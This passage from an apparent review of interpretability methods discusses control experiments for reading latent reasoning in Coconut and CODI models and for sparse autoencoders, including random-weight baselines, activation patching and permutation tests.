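A model's origin alone doesn't predict what the readout will show. All four models trained from scratch have the same kind of origin, yet the eight- and twelve-layer ones showed no step-by-step progression, and their final answer appeared early. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that models with too much capacity learn shortcuts. The twelve-layer model may simply have trained badly, since it solved far fewer puzzles than the two-layer one.

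Much of the apparent effect of origin disappears when models have the same depth. The fine-tuned GPT-2 and the deepest model trained from scratch both have 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and neither depended on its thoughts. The large difference is between 12-layer and two-layer models.

Even the 12-layer comparison changes several other things. The models trained from scratch used a vocabulary of 40 symbols instead of English text, worked on simplified puzzles, and, in the standard version, never trained on a complete written solution. In one variant, a two-layer model learned to write out its solutions before it learned to use latent thoughts. Its readings were similar, with slightly more probability on the correct next step. So training on written reasoning doesn't by itself prevent superposition.

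The readout still worked on the small models trained from scratch, which had never learned from ordinary language. It produced a sensible distribution that changed with the reasoning, even though the content of the states differed from that in GPT-2. This is some evidence against the idea that a separate origin makes a model's thoughts unreadable.

This evidence is weak, though, because the training required these models to name a category right after their thoughts, which probably helped make the thoughts readable. The models also learned from correct intermediate steps, not from rewards. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest testing looped models and the models that Butt and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, but tested neither.

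### The same patterns without recurrence

Researchers can also keep the origin fixed and remove the mechanism that is supposed to produce a pattern. Aswal and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Alongside Coconut and CODI, they trained a "pause" model that went through the same stages as Coconut but used fixed, learned tokens in place of latent thoughts. It never feeds an activation back in, so it can't reason by passing one thought to the next. As another control, they trained a Coconut model with a shuffled curriculum, in which 30 percent of the examples came from the wrong stage of training.

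On the logic puzzles, the probability of the correct candidates rose and entropy fell in both Coconut and the pause model. Hao and colleagues had taken these trends as signs of a search through several paths. The trends reversed in the GPT-2 version of Coconut with the shuffled curriculum, which, unlike the pause model, feeds its thoughts back. They therefore seem to come more from the order of training than from recurrence.

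Aswal and colleagues checked how often the logit lens showed a number from the written solution to an arithmetic problem. It did so more often for the pause model than for CODI. It also showed some of these numbers for a GPT-2 model trained only to reason in writing, when the researchers inserted thought positions into the model's input.

Unmodified GPT-2 is another control. It had been trained on text but not on these tasks, so it is "untrained" only with respect to latent reasoning. The lens found almost no intermediate results in it, so the lens doesn't create them itself. But the model still attended substantially to the inserted thought positions just before its answer, so attention to a thought doesn't show that the model has learned to reason with it.

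These results are compatible with the earlier readings of CODI. The pause model can compute an intermediate result layer by layer at a thought position, and the lens may read it correctly. But the control shows that finding the number there is not enough to conclude that latent recurrence produced it.

### Measuring influence by degrees

Aswal and colleagues then tested what the thoughts contribute. The GPT-2 models gave these results when they removed all the thoughts:

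| Model | Logic puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, shuffled curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut trained with the shuffled curriculum did better on arithmetic without its thoughts than with them. It had clearly learned another way to solve the problems, and the thoughts seem to have interfered. A model that can solve problems without its thoughts may therefore still be influenced by them when they are present.

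To measure this influence on a scale, Aswal and colleagues patched activations from a run on one problem into a run on a second problem with a different answer, and computed

indirect effect = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(unpatched)

Each KL divergence measures how far the second run's predictions are from the first run's. If copying a thought reduces the divergence from 2.0 to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.75. A value of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the original answer, and 0 means they had no effect.

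On the logic puzzles, copying the thoughts had almost no effect. On arithmetic, copying a single thought had a small effect in the GPT-2 models, but copying all of them at once restored much of the original prediction in Coconut and CODI, even though the question still contained the wrong numbers.

The two tests can disagree, so running only one can hide uncertainty. In the Llama version of Coconut, removing the thoughts cut accuracy on arithmetic from 33.2 to 12.1 percent, but copying all of them into a run on a different question had a negligible effect. Removal may have disrupted a format the model relied on, or the question in the second run may have overridden the copied thoughts.

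### A few directions carry most of the influence

Aswal and colleagues also looked for the part of a thought that matters. For each thought, they computed how a small change in every direction would change the loss on the answer. They collected these gradients over many problems and kept the smallest set of directions, B, that accounted for 95 percent of them. They then changed only that part of the thought:

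h′ = h + (α − 1) hBBᵀ

Setting α to 0 erases the part, and a value above 1 amplifies it. The control repeated this with an equal number of random directions.

GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. Coconut's thoughts needed about 12 directions in this space on the logic puzzles and 127 on arithmetic, and CODI's needed 33 on the logic puzzles and 36 on arithmetic. On arithmetic, erasing these directions lowered accuracy in every model, while erasing random directions had no effect. This is good evidence that the method found directions the models use.

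On the logic puzzles, erasing the directions did no harm, but strongly amplifying them in Coconut and the pause model changed more answers than amplifying random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that a thought the model does not need may still be able to change its answer.

Amplifying Coconut's 12 directions had more effect than amplifying 12 random ones, even though the random change was about five times as large at the same α. Coconut's directions contained only 2.6 percent of a thought's length, while 12 random directions out of 768 would typically contain about √(12/768), or 12.5 percent. But at α = 100, the amplified part alone is 2.6 times as long as the whole original thought, and the model never encounters such states in normal use. The test shows that the model is sensitive to Coconut's directions, but not that they help it solve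 puzzles.

This result shows why a tool's reconstruction score can be misleading. A component with 2.6 percent of a thought's length has less than 0.1 percent of its squared length, so an SAE could omit the directions that most affect the answer and still score almost perfectly.

### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

The most extreme control is an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. They used a common automated test of interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature from passages where it is active and is then asked to use the description to recognise where else the feature is active.

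In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Reconstruction was often similar too. The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the overlap was not simply due to the test being too easy.

SAE features from a random network can be easy to describe because the network still receives meaningful text. Every occurrence of "file" enters as the same vector, and random layers transform that vector without erasing the information that identifies the word. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that is active on "file". The description "the word 'file'" will predict that feature's activity almost perfectly, even though the network has computed nothing about files.

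Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature in trained and random models. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the models were building more abstract concepts. Features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

Critics replied that the problem was the evaluation, not SAEs. Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that features for single tokens are the easiest to describe. They also quoted a control from Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model. When the model had random weights, the researchers found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the rest.

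*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with a wider range of tests. SAEs on the trained model scored only slightly higher than SAEs on the random model on automated interpretability, but they did much better on tests of whether single features match known concepts and whether removing a few features can erase an unwanted concept. One test favoured the random model, though Karvonen and colleagues consider it misleading for comparisons between models.

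They also tested linear probes on tasks such as identifying a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news article. Probes were 94 percent accurate on the trained model and 84 percent accurate on the random model, so most of what they detected was available from the words alone. A refitted probe that reached 84 percent on a new kind of model would therefore not show that the model represents professions or topics in any useful way.

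Other measures separate trained and random models more clearly. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features this stable fell sharply, although automated interpretability scores could still be high. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in the raw coordinates of activations. With random weights, none of 175 candidates passed the paper's threshold in Qwen3.5-4B or Gemma 3 4B, and only 11 did in Mistral 7B.

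A trained model doesn't guarantee meaningful features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but restricted the SAE. They froze its encoder or decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move no more than 37 degrees from a random starting point. The restricted SAEs scored nearly as high as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on matching known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on causal edits (0.73 against 0.72).

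This weakens some of the evidence for frozen transfer. If an SAE with largely random directions can reconstruct activations fairly well, then a base model's SAE that reconstructs a chat model's activations may not have found concepts the two models share. A better test would compare the base SAE with one trained on the same base activations but with its directions kept largely random.

### Controls for a claim about transfer

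These results suggest a rule for judging whether a tool works on a new kind of model. Researchers should compare the result with an untrained model and a matched model, and then intervene on the activations. Each comparison tests a different claim:

| Comparison | Kept the same | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model with random weights | Architecture and input text | The tool detects something the model learned |
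| Matched model | Everything except the supposed cause, such as recurrence or written solutions | That cause produced the result |
| Intervention | Weights and question | The model uses what the tool detects |

A single random model is not enough for a firm conclusion, because random models vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, proposes a formal test. Researchers apply the tool to B random models and compute

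p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 19 randomly initialized models scores as high as the trained one, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A low p-value shows that the result depends on training, but it doesn't show that the model uses what the tool detects.

Some measures are meaningless for a model with random weights. For instance, the loss recovered by an SAE is of little use when the model's predictions are already useless. For latent thoughts, a pretrained model with inserted thought positions is often a more informative baseline than an untrained one, because it shows how much of a tool's reading comes from ordinary pretraining.

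Aswal and colleagues recommend intervening on a model's thoughts first, since the content of unused thoughts reveals little about how the model reasons. Several kinds of intervention are needed, because removing the thoughts, copying them between problems and changing a few directions at a time can each detect an influence that the others miss.
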